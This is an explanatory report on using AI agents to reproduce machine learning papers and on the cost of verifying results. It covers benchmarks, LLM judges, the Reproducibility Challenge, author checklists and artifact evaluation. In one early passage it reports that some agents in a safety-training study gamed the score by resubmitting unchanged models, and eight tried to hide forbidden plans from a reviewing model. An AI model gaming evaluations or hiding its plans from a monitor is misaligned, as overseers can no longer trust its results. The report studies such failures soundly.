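# Automated reproduction of machine learning papers as a way to cut the cost of verification

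## What it means to reproduce a result, and why the cost of checking matters

Reproducing a scientific result means obtaining it again, independently of the people who first reported it. In machine learning, the branch of computing that trains programs on data instead of writing out their rules, most experiments are programs, so a second group can in principle run the same experiment on its own machines. This is rarely easy, because software goes out of date, papers leave out settings, and someone has to find out why when the results differ. Researchers have recently begun to give this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) to write code, run it and act on the results. If agents do it well, checks that used to take up a specialist's time could become routine, though their value would depend on how much of a paper's claim they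 test.

### One claim and what it rests on

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, in small language models. For each kind, their top-ranked method beat the untouched model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers) that the agents had never seen. A reader who concludes from the deception result that an agent can make a model more honest is relying on a chain of five steps.

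The number was obtained: somebody trained the model, ran the test and got the reported score. On the benchmarks that the agents could practise against, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untouched model's score and the optimum is the best score possible. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 would have closed half the gap.

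Reproducing a result depends partly on whether the code does what the paper says. To check this, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write up its method before training. A second language model then compared the write-up with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance. A later scan still flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model.

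It is fairly simple to check that the comparison with the untouched model is fair. This is harder for the paper's comparison of the agents with 28 human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and decline to treat the result as a direct comparison.

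The claim depends on the measure capturing the property named. In this paper, "deception" means that a model, when pressured, states something it privately knows to be false. A model might stop doing that on test questions and still mislead people in other ways, and the paper calls its evaluations "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly.

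The conclusion is broader than what was tested. The agents tuned a model with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for about thirty minutes on one processor. Chen and colleagues then tried the winning methods on models up to 4.7 times larger and in simulated conversations of several turns, and the gains mostly held. They did not test whether the gains survive heavy further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well go through.

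### Which check tests which link

A rerun tests whether the released code produces the reported number, so it repeats any mistake in that code. A rebuild involves writing the method again from its description. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), an account of a reproducibility programme at the leading machine learning conference NeurIPS, argues that rebuilding is useful because having the code does not guarantee that it is correct. If someone else, working only from the paper, gets the same number, the description was probably complete and the original code probably followed it. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the original, the description or the rebuilder.

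Neither kind of check is much help in detecting an unfair comparison. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, give the example of metric learning, a technique for teaching programs which items resemble each other. Papers in that field credited new methods with large gains over older ones, but the experiments had also changed the network's layers and the training procedure. Anyone could have rerun those experiments and got the same numbers, but they would have learned little about the method.

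A replication tests the same claim on new data, new models or a new design, so it can test links that a rerun doesn't. The deception study's tests on larger models are a kind of replication, though the original team ran them. Expert reading covers the most links but is weakest at the start of the chain, because a reader can't tell whether a plausible number was ever obtained.

| What has to hold | Rerun | Rebuild | Replication | Expert reading |
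|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number was obtained | Tests it directly | A match supports it; a miss is ambiguous | Indirect support at most | Catches only implausible numbers |
| The code does what the paper says | Repeats any mistake in the code | Tests it | Tests it only if the code is new too | Tests it if the expert reads the code |
| The comparison is fair | Repeats the comparison | Repeats the comparison | Tests it if the new design changes the comparison | Tests it |
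| The measure captures the property | No | No | Tests it if the design adds a second measure | The main check |
| The conclusion extends beyond the test | No | No | Tests it for the new cases tried | An informed guess |

A result is valid if, assuming it is correct, it supports the paper's conclusion. Validity depends on the comparison, the measure and how broad the conclusion is. A paper's results can be reproduced in every rerun and still not support its conclusion.

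### Words that different bodies use differently

Sources disagree about what to call it when someone writes new code for a paper's method and runs it on the same public dataset. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), an American report covering all the sciences, requires the same data and code for reproducibility and new data for replicability, so this case fits neither definition. Pineau and colleagues would call the result "robust". Raff and colleagues count it as replicability, which for them requires different code, different data, or both.

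The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to computing papers whose results others have confirmed, would probably also call it "replicated". Before 2020 it would have said "reproduced". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words to match other sciences. "Reproduced" now means that an independent group got the result using the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means that the group developed its own. The meaning of an ACM badge on an older article therefore depends on which version of the rules it follows.

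Machine learning authors use these terms even more loosely. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers whose authors said they were about reproducibility or a related term, and found eight different subjects. The largest group, about a fifth, dealt with how to decide whether one model is better than another, which has more to do with comparing models fairly than with getting the same number again.

From here on, a reproduction is any independent attempt to obtain a paper's reported result again, whether by rerun or rebuild. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 NeurIPS papers for AI agents to reproduce, uses the word the same way. Replication keeps its wider sense of a new test of the same claim. An artifact is anything released with a paper that a reproduction can use: code, data, logs, or the model's weights (its trained parameters).

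Graders judge a reproduction attempt using a pinned result and a tolerance. The pinned result is the one number and experimental setting, fixed before the run, that the attempt must recover. For a paper on tuning image-recognition models, Salunkhe and colleagues pinned an accuracy of 79.42% on one set of satellite images. The tolerance is how far the new number can be from the original and still count as a success.

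### Agents and the models that grade them

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. The language model chooses an action, such as installing a package or starting a training run, software carries it out, and the output goes back to the model, which chooses again. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define a research agent by who chooses the next step, so a system doesn't qualify if a human directs every step.

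In *RECLAIM*, the agent receives the paper's source text, links to whatever the authors released, the specific result to reproduce, and a limited amount of GPU time. It has to set up the environment itself, fix what breaks, decide how to use its GPU time, and report what it ran, what it measured and whether it concluded that the result reproduced. Of the four models tested, the best at each level of difficulty reproduced 41% of papers when code, data and weights were all available, and 15% when there was no code.

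Someone then has to check whether the agent's report is true. Salunkhe and colleagues had 400 attempts to mark, so they gave the job to another large language model (LLM), known in this role as an LLM judge. They instructed it to treat the report as unverified, trace each number back to the execution that produced it, and recompute scores from saved files where the logs leave doubt. A number copied from the paper earns zero. The judge doesn't repeat the experiment. Human graders who marked the same runs without seeing the judge's scores mostly agreed with it about which papers had been reproduced. The F1 score, which falls when the judge passes a failure or fails a success, was 0.82 out of 1.

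So the judge decides only whether this attempt recovered the pinned result by honest means, not whether that result supports the paper's conclusion.

### Cheaper papers, dearer checks

Verification cost is the money and expert time needed to decide whether a published claim can be relied on. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) breaks this work into identifying the central claims, finding the evidence offered for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and judging whether the evidence supports the claims. A paper's author organises the argument once, but every later checker has to reconstruct it. Ma holds that validity is often the most laborious part to check, because a reader can guess at novelty and importance from the abstract but not at validity.

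Meanwhile, writing papers has become easier. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites an estimate that researchers who took up language models produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that with k times as many manuscripts and the same reviewers, each manuscript gets about 1/k of the attention. With the same reviewers, each NeurIPS submission in 2025 would have received about 44% of the attention it would have had in 2020. The organisers recruited more reviewers, but The Decoder connects the rush to recruit with poorer matching of reviewers to papers and less thorough reviews.

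Some direct evidence suggests that reviewers don't check papers thoroughly. GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for verifying citations, examined 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had passed each of those 51 papers. An invented reference is one of the easiest faults to detect, so probably few of the reviewers ran the code.

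Achim reports industry data on reviewer fatigue in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The amount of reviewing per paper has fallen, but the total number of accepted invitations probably held steady or grew a little, because the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same years.

Achim argues that the result can be worse than simple dilution. In his economic model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambition used to be a fair signal of quality because weak researchers found it hard to fake. As papers become easier to produce, that signal becomes less reliable. The editor can demand still more ambitious work to stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones, but ambitious work takes longer to review, and past some point no finite supply of reviewers is enough. More of the scrutiny then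 goes to weaker papers, and reviewers, who in the model give their time for the sake of the science, give less of it.

This result is theoretical and assumes that the editor cannot observe a paper's quality. If the editor can, the same technical progress does no harm in the model and may help. The model also has two remedies relevant to automated reproduction, which are to reduce the reviewer time each check needs and to give the editor more information about a paper before a reviewer reads it. An inexpensive, trustworthy rerun would do some of both.

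Papers written by agents may be hard to check by machine. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run. If language models both write and judge the papers, they may make the same mistakes in both roles. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who rely on AI summaries and finds that once AI-written papers pass a certain share of the literature, their shared errors can dominate the consensus.

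### Why safety results raise the stakes

If a paper overstates an image classifier's accuracy by a point, some later researcher wastes a few weeks, but an overstated claim that a training method removes deception could become part of the case for releasing a model to the public. Methods may move quickly from paper to product. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten misbehaviours, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues warn that the audit covers only those ten misbehaviours, so the score is little evidence of how the model behaves overall.

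In that study, too, agents were much cheaper than people, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents produced 1,601 methods, more than people could check by rerunning them. Spending just one hour on each would cost about $240,000 at the researchers' rate. Salunkhe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their staff increasingly leave running experiments to agents, while still judging for themselves which results to trust.

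That judgement is now the scarce part, and it depends on every step from the number to the conclusion. A machine can clearly help check the number and the code. It is much less clear how well it can check the comparison, the measure and how widely the conclusion applies, what each of those checks would cost, and how much an expert would still have to decide afterwards.

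## Reproduction by people: the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Until recently, checking whether a machine learning result could be reproduced required a person willing to try. Since 2018, the organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) have invited researchers to choose a published paper, test its claims and write up their findings. The turnout gives some idea of how much of this work people will do.

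### From course exercise to conference track

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched the challenge at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. University teachers took it up, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its whole curriculum around it. In *MLRC 2026*, a short history and announcement from NeurIPS, the organisers describe the early editions as valuable training, especially for people starting a research career.

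*ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams submitted 74 reports to the 2022 edition, down from 102 the year before, and that 45 passed peer review. Most participants were students doing the work for a course. They could test all of a paper's central claims or only some, and they could reuse the original code, though the organisers encouraged them to do more than run it. An accepted report might therefore be a rerun, a rebuild or a mixture, and might cover only part of the paper. Judging the reports also took a lot of labour, and the organisers drew on hundreds of volunteer reviewers.

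Since then the organisers have mostly worked on giving researchers more reason to take part. In 2023 they moved publication from ReScience, a journal for reproductions across the computational sciences, to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known machine learning journal with open reviews. They also arranged for authors to present reports as posters at NeurIPS. Sinha (2024) announced the eighth edition as the first with its own in-person conference, and it took place at Princeton in August 2025. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS.

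The organisers also changed their minds about what makes a good report. They now hold that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that the most useful submissions took a specific claim, tried it in new settings and looked for its limits. This moves the challenge from reproduction towards replication. The 2026 call still welcomes reports that only confirm a number, but these are the least celebrated, even though a reader deciding whether to rely on a paper may need that confirmation.

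### How a report reaches the 2026 track

Anyone can enter a study that TMLR has accepted. The authors follow TMLR's ordinary guidelines, and TMLR's reviewers assess the study. If it is successful, it receives a label called a reproducibility certification. The authors can then submit the paper to the NeurIPS track, or one of TMLR's area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee decisions) can nominate it. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the MLRC committee then does only a light check, mainly of whether the paper fits the track. The authors present in person in Sydney in December 2026, but the paper remains a TMLR publication and does not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

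The call has few requirements for the report itself. Reproducibility must be its central focus, and the papers it tests must have appeared at a leading conference or journal since 2025, which rules out older work that many people may still rely on. Confirmations, partial confirmations and failures are welcome. The call doesn't specify which result to test or how closely it must match the original, so authors have to justify their own standard to TMLR's reviewers. Authors are strongly encouraged to share their code and asked to deposit it in a permanent public archive, but sharing isn't compulsory. That seems a strange gap in a track about reproducibility, because a reader who doubts a failed reproduction will want to see what the team ran.

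The call's topics include AI tools for replicating papers, both studies that use them and studies that evaluate them. It has no rule on how much of the work an agent may do, so a team could apparently have an agent carry out every run, as long as the paper satisfied TMLR's reviewers and complied with its policies. TMLR has already published work of roughly this kind. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare the claims of 100 papers with their code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code they could retrieve. Eleven researchers then checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong, or 10% if trivial findings also count as errors. The study was mainly a code audit and did not repeat the papers' experiments in full.

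NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026: Announcing the Accepted Papers* reports that the committee accepted 16 papers for 2026, about one for every 1,350 papers submitted to NeurIPS the year before. This ratio slightly understates how much work is reproduced, since one report can examine several papers and people publish reproductions elsewhere, but no plausible correction would bring the number of reproduced papers close to the number submitted.

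Much of TMLR's work in this area re-examines a single paper. Among the journal's 1,432 papers for 2025, ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025* lists re-examinations, each by four or five authors, of a test of language models' negotiating skills, a study of cooperation among language model agents, and a method for explaining the decisions of one type of neural network. The certification can also go to broader work. In one week of May 2026, TMLR (2026) gave it to a four-person re-examination of the FairDICE method and to a study, co-written by the prominent researcher Yann LeCun, of what makes one kind of planning system succeed.

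### One person, 255 papers

The challenge's figures don't show how often a competent person succeeds in reproducing a paper, because teams choose their papers and reviewers then select among the reports. The best-known estimate comes from Edward Raff, who later led the terminology survey described above. He had spent eight years implementing published algorithms from scratch for a software library and keeping notes. His NeurIPS 2019 study, which he summarises in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, covers every paper he had attempted up to 2017, except those where he had seen the authors' code beforehand or knew the authors personally.

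That left 255 papers, all of which he had tried to rebuild. He had succeeded with 162, a little under two thirds. He then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success.

Papers were easier to reproduce if they stated their hyperparameters (the settings that a researcher chooses and the program does not learn), were easy to read, or had fewer equations per page. Raff thinks the last two are mostly the same effect. He was surprised that papers with detailed pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) were no easier to reproduce than papers with no pseudocode, and that small worked examples made no difference. The least helpful kind of pseudocode was a bulleted list of steps with the details in other sections.

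Raff also found that the release of code was at best a weak predictor of success. He had excluded every paper whose code he had looked at, so the finding suggests only that authors who release code write descriptions that are little or no more complete than other authors' descriptions. It doesn't test whether code is useful to someone checking a paper.

The largest difference was between papers whose authors answered Raff's emails and papers whose authors didn't. He emailed questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The replies can't explain the whole difference, since authors who answer questions may also have kept good records and had a method that worked. But one success in 24 is far below his overall rate, and if all 50 papers were among the 255, he reproduced about 68% of those he never asked about. Some papers seem to have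 left out information that only their authors could supply, and an agent working from such a paper alone would lack it too.

Raff acknowledges the limits of a record kept by one person. He failed with every paper he tried on fairness and on Bayesian methods (which represent uncertainty as probabilities), and he attributes this to his own background rather than to the state of those fields. He treats his success rate as a lower bound, because specialists might have succeeded where he failed. This is reasonable for the 255 papers, but less so for machine learning as a whole, because he picked papers he wanted to implement and probably avoided ones that looked hopeless.

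The record is also only a rough guide to effort. Eight years for 255 papers averages one every eleven or twelve days, but some attempts must have overlapped and he had other work, so the average could be far from the time he spent on a typical paper. The record also covers papers from before 2018, when few experiments needed nearly as much computing power as many do now.

### Why so few people do it

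Time is the obvious reason. Iversen and colleagues say that reading an unfamiliar codebase in detail is often too much work for a volunteer reviewer, and that hardly anyone verifies the reproducibility checklists that authors fill in about their own papers. Establishing that a paper has a deep flaw takes even longer. In *Position*, which argues for a new conference track, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) say that in their experience it takes well over the several weeks that a conference gives its reviewers, because the critic has to find the flaw, demonstrate it conclusively and show that it matters.

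Someone who spends the time to reproduce a paper may get little credit for it. The challenge's organisers point out that reviewers usually reward new methods, record results and new datasets, and a reproduction offers none of these. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the widely used machine learning software PyTorch, called his keynote at the Princeton meeting "Reproducibility Is a Heroic Act: Not Efficient, Not Legal, Not Credited", according to the programme in ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2025*. Perhaps this is also why students have done so much of the work, since they can earn a course grade for it without producing anything new.

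Schaeffer and colleagues give an example of how the lack of credit discourages researchers from publishing corrections. One paper claimed that a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, beat the standard one. A researcher named Jordan found that the standard one had been badly tuned in the comparison. He said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field would not value such a paper. In another case, involving a method called Doc2Vec, the second author has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, and a reader can learn of the problem only by piecing together comments from around the internet or coming across a later paper that did so.

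Criticising published work can also upset people. A critical paper may go to a reviewer with ties to the work it criticises, though Schaeffer and colleagues think reviewers more often don't care about the earlier paper. Junior researchers who can't reproduce a result from a famous laboratory may face unfair criticism and start to doubt their own competence. If they take the argument to social media, the size of each side's following can matter more than the evidence. An unfounded accusation there can damage an honest author, and an author who is at fault can point out that the paper passed peer review and wait for people to lose interest. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of this rests on anecdote and personal experience, since hardly anyone has studied it.

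### A track for refutations

They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the large conferences. They argue that a conference has no good way to correct its own record, because it has no standing editorial board that could attach a correction to a paper or remove it, and it cannot force authors to withdraw a paper. Reviewers in the new track would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it addresses something central to the original paper, and how influential that paper is. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS has created a separate track before, for datasets and benchmarks, because researchers had too little incentive to submit them.

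The proposal is not a rival to the challenge, and two of the proposal's authors, Koustuv Sinha and Jessica Zosa Forde, helped run the challenge's 2025 edition. They see the challenge as mainly testing whether a result holds up when someone tries it again, while the new track would also cover papers whose results hold up but whose conclusions don't.

The dispute over "model collapse" is an example of such a critique. Several conference papers and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues claimed that generative models (models that produce text or images) would degrade quickly as the internet filled up with the output of earlier models. In their experiments, each new model was trained only on the previous model's output. The critics changed only that condition, training each new model on a mixture of real and generated data, which is closer to what developers would do. They found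 little or no degradation. They concluded that models do collapse when trained only on generated data, but that this assumption is unrealistic, so the forecast about future models doesn't follow.

A rerun or a careful rebuild would presumably have succeeded, so finding the problem took a replication, and someone had to suspect the assumption first. Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral, as several of them wrote the critical papers. Still, most of their other examples are also problems that a rerun or rebuild would likely miss. In one, researchers had treated an upper bound as an exact equation. In another, critics argued that the main contribution of a prize-winning paper had already been in the literature for eight years. They also cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint that InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private, was published without a definition of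 "private". Without one, nobody could show that the method failed.

One objection to the proposal is that the existing tracks already publish important critiques. For example, a 2021 paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent publications in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, was accepted and won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that it is harder to get a critique through review than other papers, and that this one came after the field had lost years to apparent progress. They take more seriously the worry that a dedicated track would attract nitpicking or coordinated attacks on well-known authors, and they rely on the review criteria and the right of reply to prevent this.

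Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool first reported that it didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would guard against this with strict standards and perhaps several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers. Their track would need some of the most qualified reviewers for longer than usual, even though they reject a general reform of peer review partly because there are too few qualified reviewers.

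The 2026 reproducibility track satisfies part of the proposal. It has the standing of a large conference and accepts studies that extend a claim to new settings, so a future critique like the one of model collapse might well qualify. However, the call doesn't provide for linking a report to the original paper or for a reply from that paper's authors. Neither the track nor the proposal would cover most papers, because a critic has to think a paper important enough to be worth months of work. The agent-run trial in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instead aimed to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, whether or not anyone had a reason to doubt them.

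## What authors release: checklists, artifact evaluation and executable papers

An agent reproducing all of a conference's papers has to work with whatever their authors released. Conferences and publishers have tried to improve these releases with author checklists, committees that try out the code, and papers that readers can run. They designed these measures for human readers, but agents now have to use the same releases.

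### Checklists and code policies

NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist at a leading AI conference in 2019, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR asks only for an optional statement. In its *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), which is typical, the language-processing conference NAACL asks for a clear description of the model, a link to the code with its dependencies, the computing equipment, the average running time and the number of parameters.

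At NeurIPS, authors answer each checklist question with yes, no or "n/a" and cite the part of the paper that supports the answer. They can add a sentence or two of justification (NeurIPS, 2022). According to a later copy of the guidelines, the organisers will reject any paper without the checklist before it reaches a reviewer. In the evaluations and datasets track, reviewers can take the answers into account, but a "no" is not normally a reason to reject a paper (NeurIPS, 2026).

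So authors have to disclose what they left out, but nobody has to check that they included what they claim. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a language-model assistant that the NeurIPS organisers tried in 2024. It examined authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements. The organisers withheld its feedback from reviewers to avoid biasing their decisions, so it could help careful authors but gave reviewers no extra way to check the answers.

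NeurIPS and ICML both encourage authors to submit code. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) asks for code that ideally runs as submitted, and for an explanation if it doesn't, such as a need for special hardware. Code and data must fit into a 100-megabyte file, which is far too small for the weights of most language models. ICML (2026) tells authors that the availability of code will count in its decisions, but it lets reviewers ignore supplementary files. Authors who want to cite their code in the final ICML paper have to find a permanent archive for it themselves.

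NeurIPS also forbids reviewers to share submitted code with anyone, including any language model that the conference hasn't approved. A reviewer who wanted an agent to rerun the code would therefore need the organisers' approval, and would probably have to run the agent on their computers.

### Eleven years of papers

Coakley and colleagues measured how much authors' habits have changed. They had a language model read all 56,800 papers that NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI published from 2014 to 2024, of which 52,328 reported experiments. For each paper with experiments, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions: whether the paper offered code, used open datasets, explained how it divided the data, gave pseudocode, and described the hardware, the software versions and the experimental setup. The model had to support each answer with a quoted passage.

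The share of papers with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The share that met at least five of the seven criteria rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. Only 1.7% of papers met all seven.

These figures are based on the papers' text. A paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link, and nobody checked whether the link worked or what it led to. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) examined 1,008 code repositories from ICML 2024 papers. They found that 95% had a README, the file that introduces a project, but only about half had a licence. Around 90% of the repositories used Python, but only 39.2% had either of the two standard files that list the software libraries a Python project needs. Some of the others may have listed their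 libraries elsewhere. NeurIPS explicitly asks authors for these files, but repositories from NeurIPS papers were no more likely to have them.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results someone could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They did not try to reproduce any of them. They took two success rates from an earlier study and applied them to every year:

estimated share = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only).

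For 2024 this gives 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27%, or about 64%, which equals the share of papers with code and data only by coincidence. Papers that use private data add nothing to the total.

The two rates come from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They set out to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies and dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six of the seven that came with code and data, and five of the 15 that came with data only. These successes include studies that reproduced only in part. With only seven studies in the first group, the kind of confidence interval that Coakley and colleagues use puts its true rate between about 49% and 97%.

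Applying the same rates to every year is also a problem. Few authors shared code in 2014, and those who did may have been unusually careful. Now that most authors share it, the average release could well be worse. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, and it is best read as another way of saying that more authors share code and data.

There is little evidence that the checklists caused most of the improvement. If they had, the seven shares should have risen faster after each conference introduced its checklist, but this happened in only 15 of the 35 comparisons across the five conferences, no better than chance. Most of the trends had begun years earlier. The exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster at every conference and most of all at NeurIPS, where the annual rise went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

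This is a fairly weak test, because ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist and a share already near 100% can't keep rising quickly. It suggests that checklists mostly formalized a norm authors were already adopting, but it doesn't show that checklists are useless.

### Artifact evaluation

Even when a link leads to code, the code may not work. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting got the code running for fewer than half of the computer science papers they tried, without checking whether the results matched. Conferences in software engineering, computer systems and security address this through artifact evaluation, in which a committee tries out what authors release. A software engineering conference introduced it in 2011, and the systems conference SOSP and the security conference USENIX Security adopted it around 2020.

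Artifact evaluation is usually voluntary and takes place after the conference accepts a paper, so the result doesn't affect acceptance. Authors submit their code and data with instructions and a list of the claims that the artifact supports. The evaluators, many of them doctoral students, first check that everything installs and that a small example runs. They can send the authors anonymous questions, so a missing file doesn't have to end the evaluation. They then run the main experiments, or smaller versions if those would take too long, and compare the output with the paper.

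The committee can then award badges, which appear on the published article. Many conferences use ACM's:

| ACM badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive | Whether it is complete or runs at all |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Evaluators found it documented, complete, relevant to the paper and able to run | Whether it produces the paper's results |
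| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | It is also clear and well organised enough for others to build on | Whether it produces the paper's results |
| Results Reproduced | People other than the authors obtained the main results with the authors' artifact | Whether the code has mistakes, and whether the results support the conclusion |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' artifact | Whether the results support the conclusion |

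A paper can earn the "Available" badge without anyone having run the code, so the badge is not a mark of quality. "Reproduced" is much stronger because it requires a successful rerun. The numbers don't have to be identical, since ACM accepts differences that leave the paper's main claims intact, and the evaluators decide which differences qualify. A badge also describes the artifact as it was when the committee tried it, and the code may stop working a year later because the libraries it needs have changed.

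Evaluators spend much of their time installing software and finding out why it fails, which an agent could plausibly do. The conversation with the authors would be harder to replace. Raff had far more success with papers whose authors answered his questions, and artifact evaluation nearly guarantees that they will answer.

### Papers that run

An executable paper lets readers rerun the analysis behind a figure or table from within the document. The publisher Elsevier held a competition for such formats in 2011. The winner, Collage, let authors embed code in an article for readers to run on a remote server. Another entry, SHARE, gave readers a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which the authors had already installed everything. The journal *eLife* published its first executable article in 2019. Publishers had to keep special software running for these formats, and none became a normal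 way to publish machine learning research.

Notebooks did become common. A notebook is a file that combines text, code and output, usually made with the free software Jupyter. It looks like an executable paper but doesn't include the libraries and data its code uses. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, reran hundreds of thousands of notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. About 24% ran without an error and 4% gave the same results as before. The most common causes of failure were missing libraries, missing data and "hidden state", where the saved code no longer matches the saved output because the author ran parts of the notebook out of order or deleted a part after running it.

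Those notebooks included students' exercises and abandoned projects. In *Computational Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks from Biomedical Publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) studied only notebooks linked to published articles and found similar results. They collected 27,271 notebooks and tried to rerun the 15,817 that used Python and listed their libraries in a standard file. They could still install all the listed libraries for 10,388 of these. Of those, 1,203 ran to the end and 879 gave results identical to the originals.

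Identical output is a strict standard, since a notebook that prints the current date would fail it. But nearly nine in ten of the notebooks whose libraries installed stopped with an error, often because the code needed an unlisted library or a file that existed only on the authors' computer.

A container prevents some of these failures by packaging a program with the exact versions of the libraries it needs. It can't restore a dataset that somebody has taken offline or a commercial language model that its owner has withdrawn. Notebooks and containers also don't necessarily show which command produced which number in the paper.

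An agent can repair many of these faults more easily than the automatic scripts in the two notebook studies could, because it can read the error message, guess which library is missing and try again. Gundersen and colleagues found that poorly documented or partly missing code didn't prevent human researchers from succeeding either, as long as the authors had shared it, though seven such papers are weak evidence. Poorly documented data was a bigger problem. If a paper doesn't explain which examples the authors set aside for testing, a competent agent may choose a different set and get a different number without seeing any error.

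### A task description for machines

An agent reproducing a paper needs to know exactly what to run, on which data, and what number should come out. In most papers this information is scattered over the main text, the appendix and the code. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors put it in one structured, machine-readable file. The format extends Croissant, an existing standard for describing datasets.

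A Croissant Tasks file has separate fields for the input data, the output, the model or code that performs the task, the computing environment, and the metrics with their values. Benjelloun and colleagues illustrate it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models in 57 subjects. Their example file links to the published questions, names the model and records its accuracy, 25.9%. The file can also have separate entries for large subject areas such as the humanities.

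The format also allows separate files for the problem and the solution. The problem file for MMLU supplies the questions, requires every answer to be a letter from A to D, and specifies accuracy as the metric. It leaves blanks for the model and the result. Anyone who tests a model then publishes a solution file that fills in the blanks, and software can check that nothing is missing. For a reproduction, the solution file would identify the pinned result, so the checker wouldn't have to search the paper for it.

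Benjelloun and colleagues expect old code to stop working and would rather have an agent write new code from the description. They tested this on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025. An agent first converted each paper into a task file, which captured 97.4% of the required details on average. It missed only three settings, all from one paper. An agent then implemented one model from each paper, working from either the task file or the paper itself. Human experts judged how many of the paper's metrics it had implemented correctly.

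The agent got 97.1% right with the task file and 90% with the paper. The whole difference comes from one paper, NOVA, a test of how well models find rare abnormalities in brain scans, where the agent scored 85.7% with the file and 50% with the paper. It scored 100% on the other four papers either way. A human guided it with up to three prompts. The experiment shows that an agent can work from such a file, but it gives little reason to think that most papers need one.

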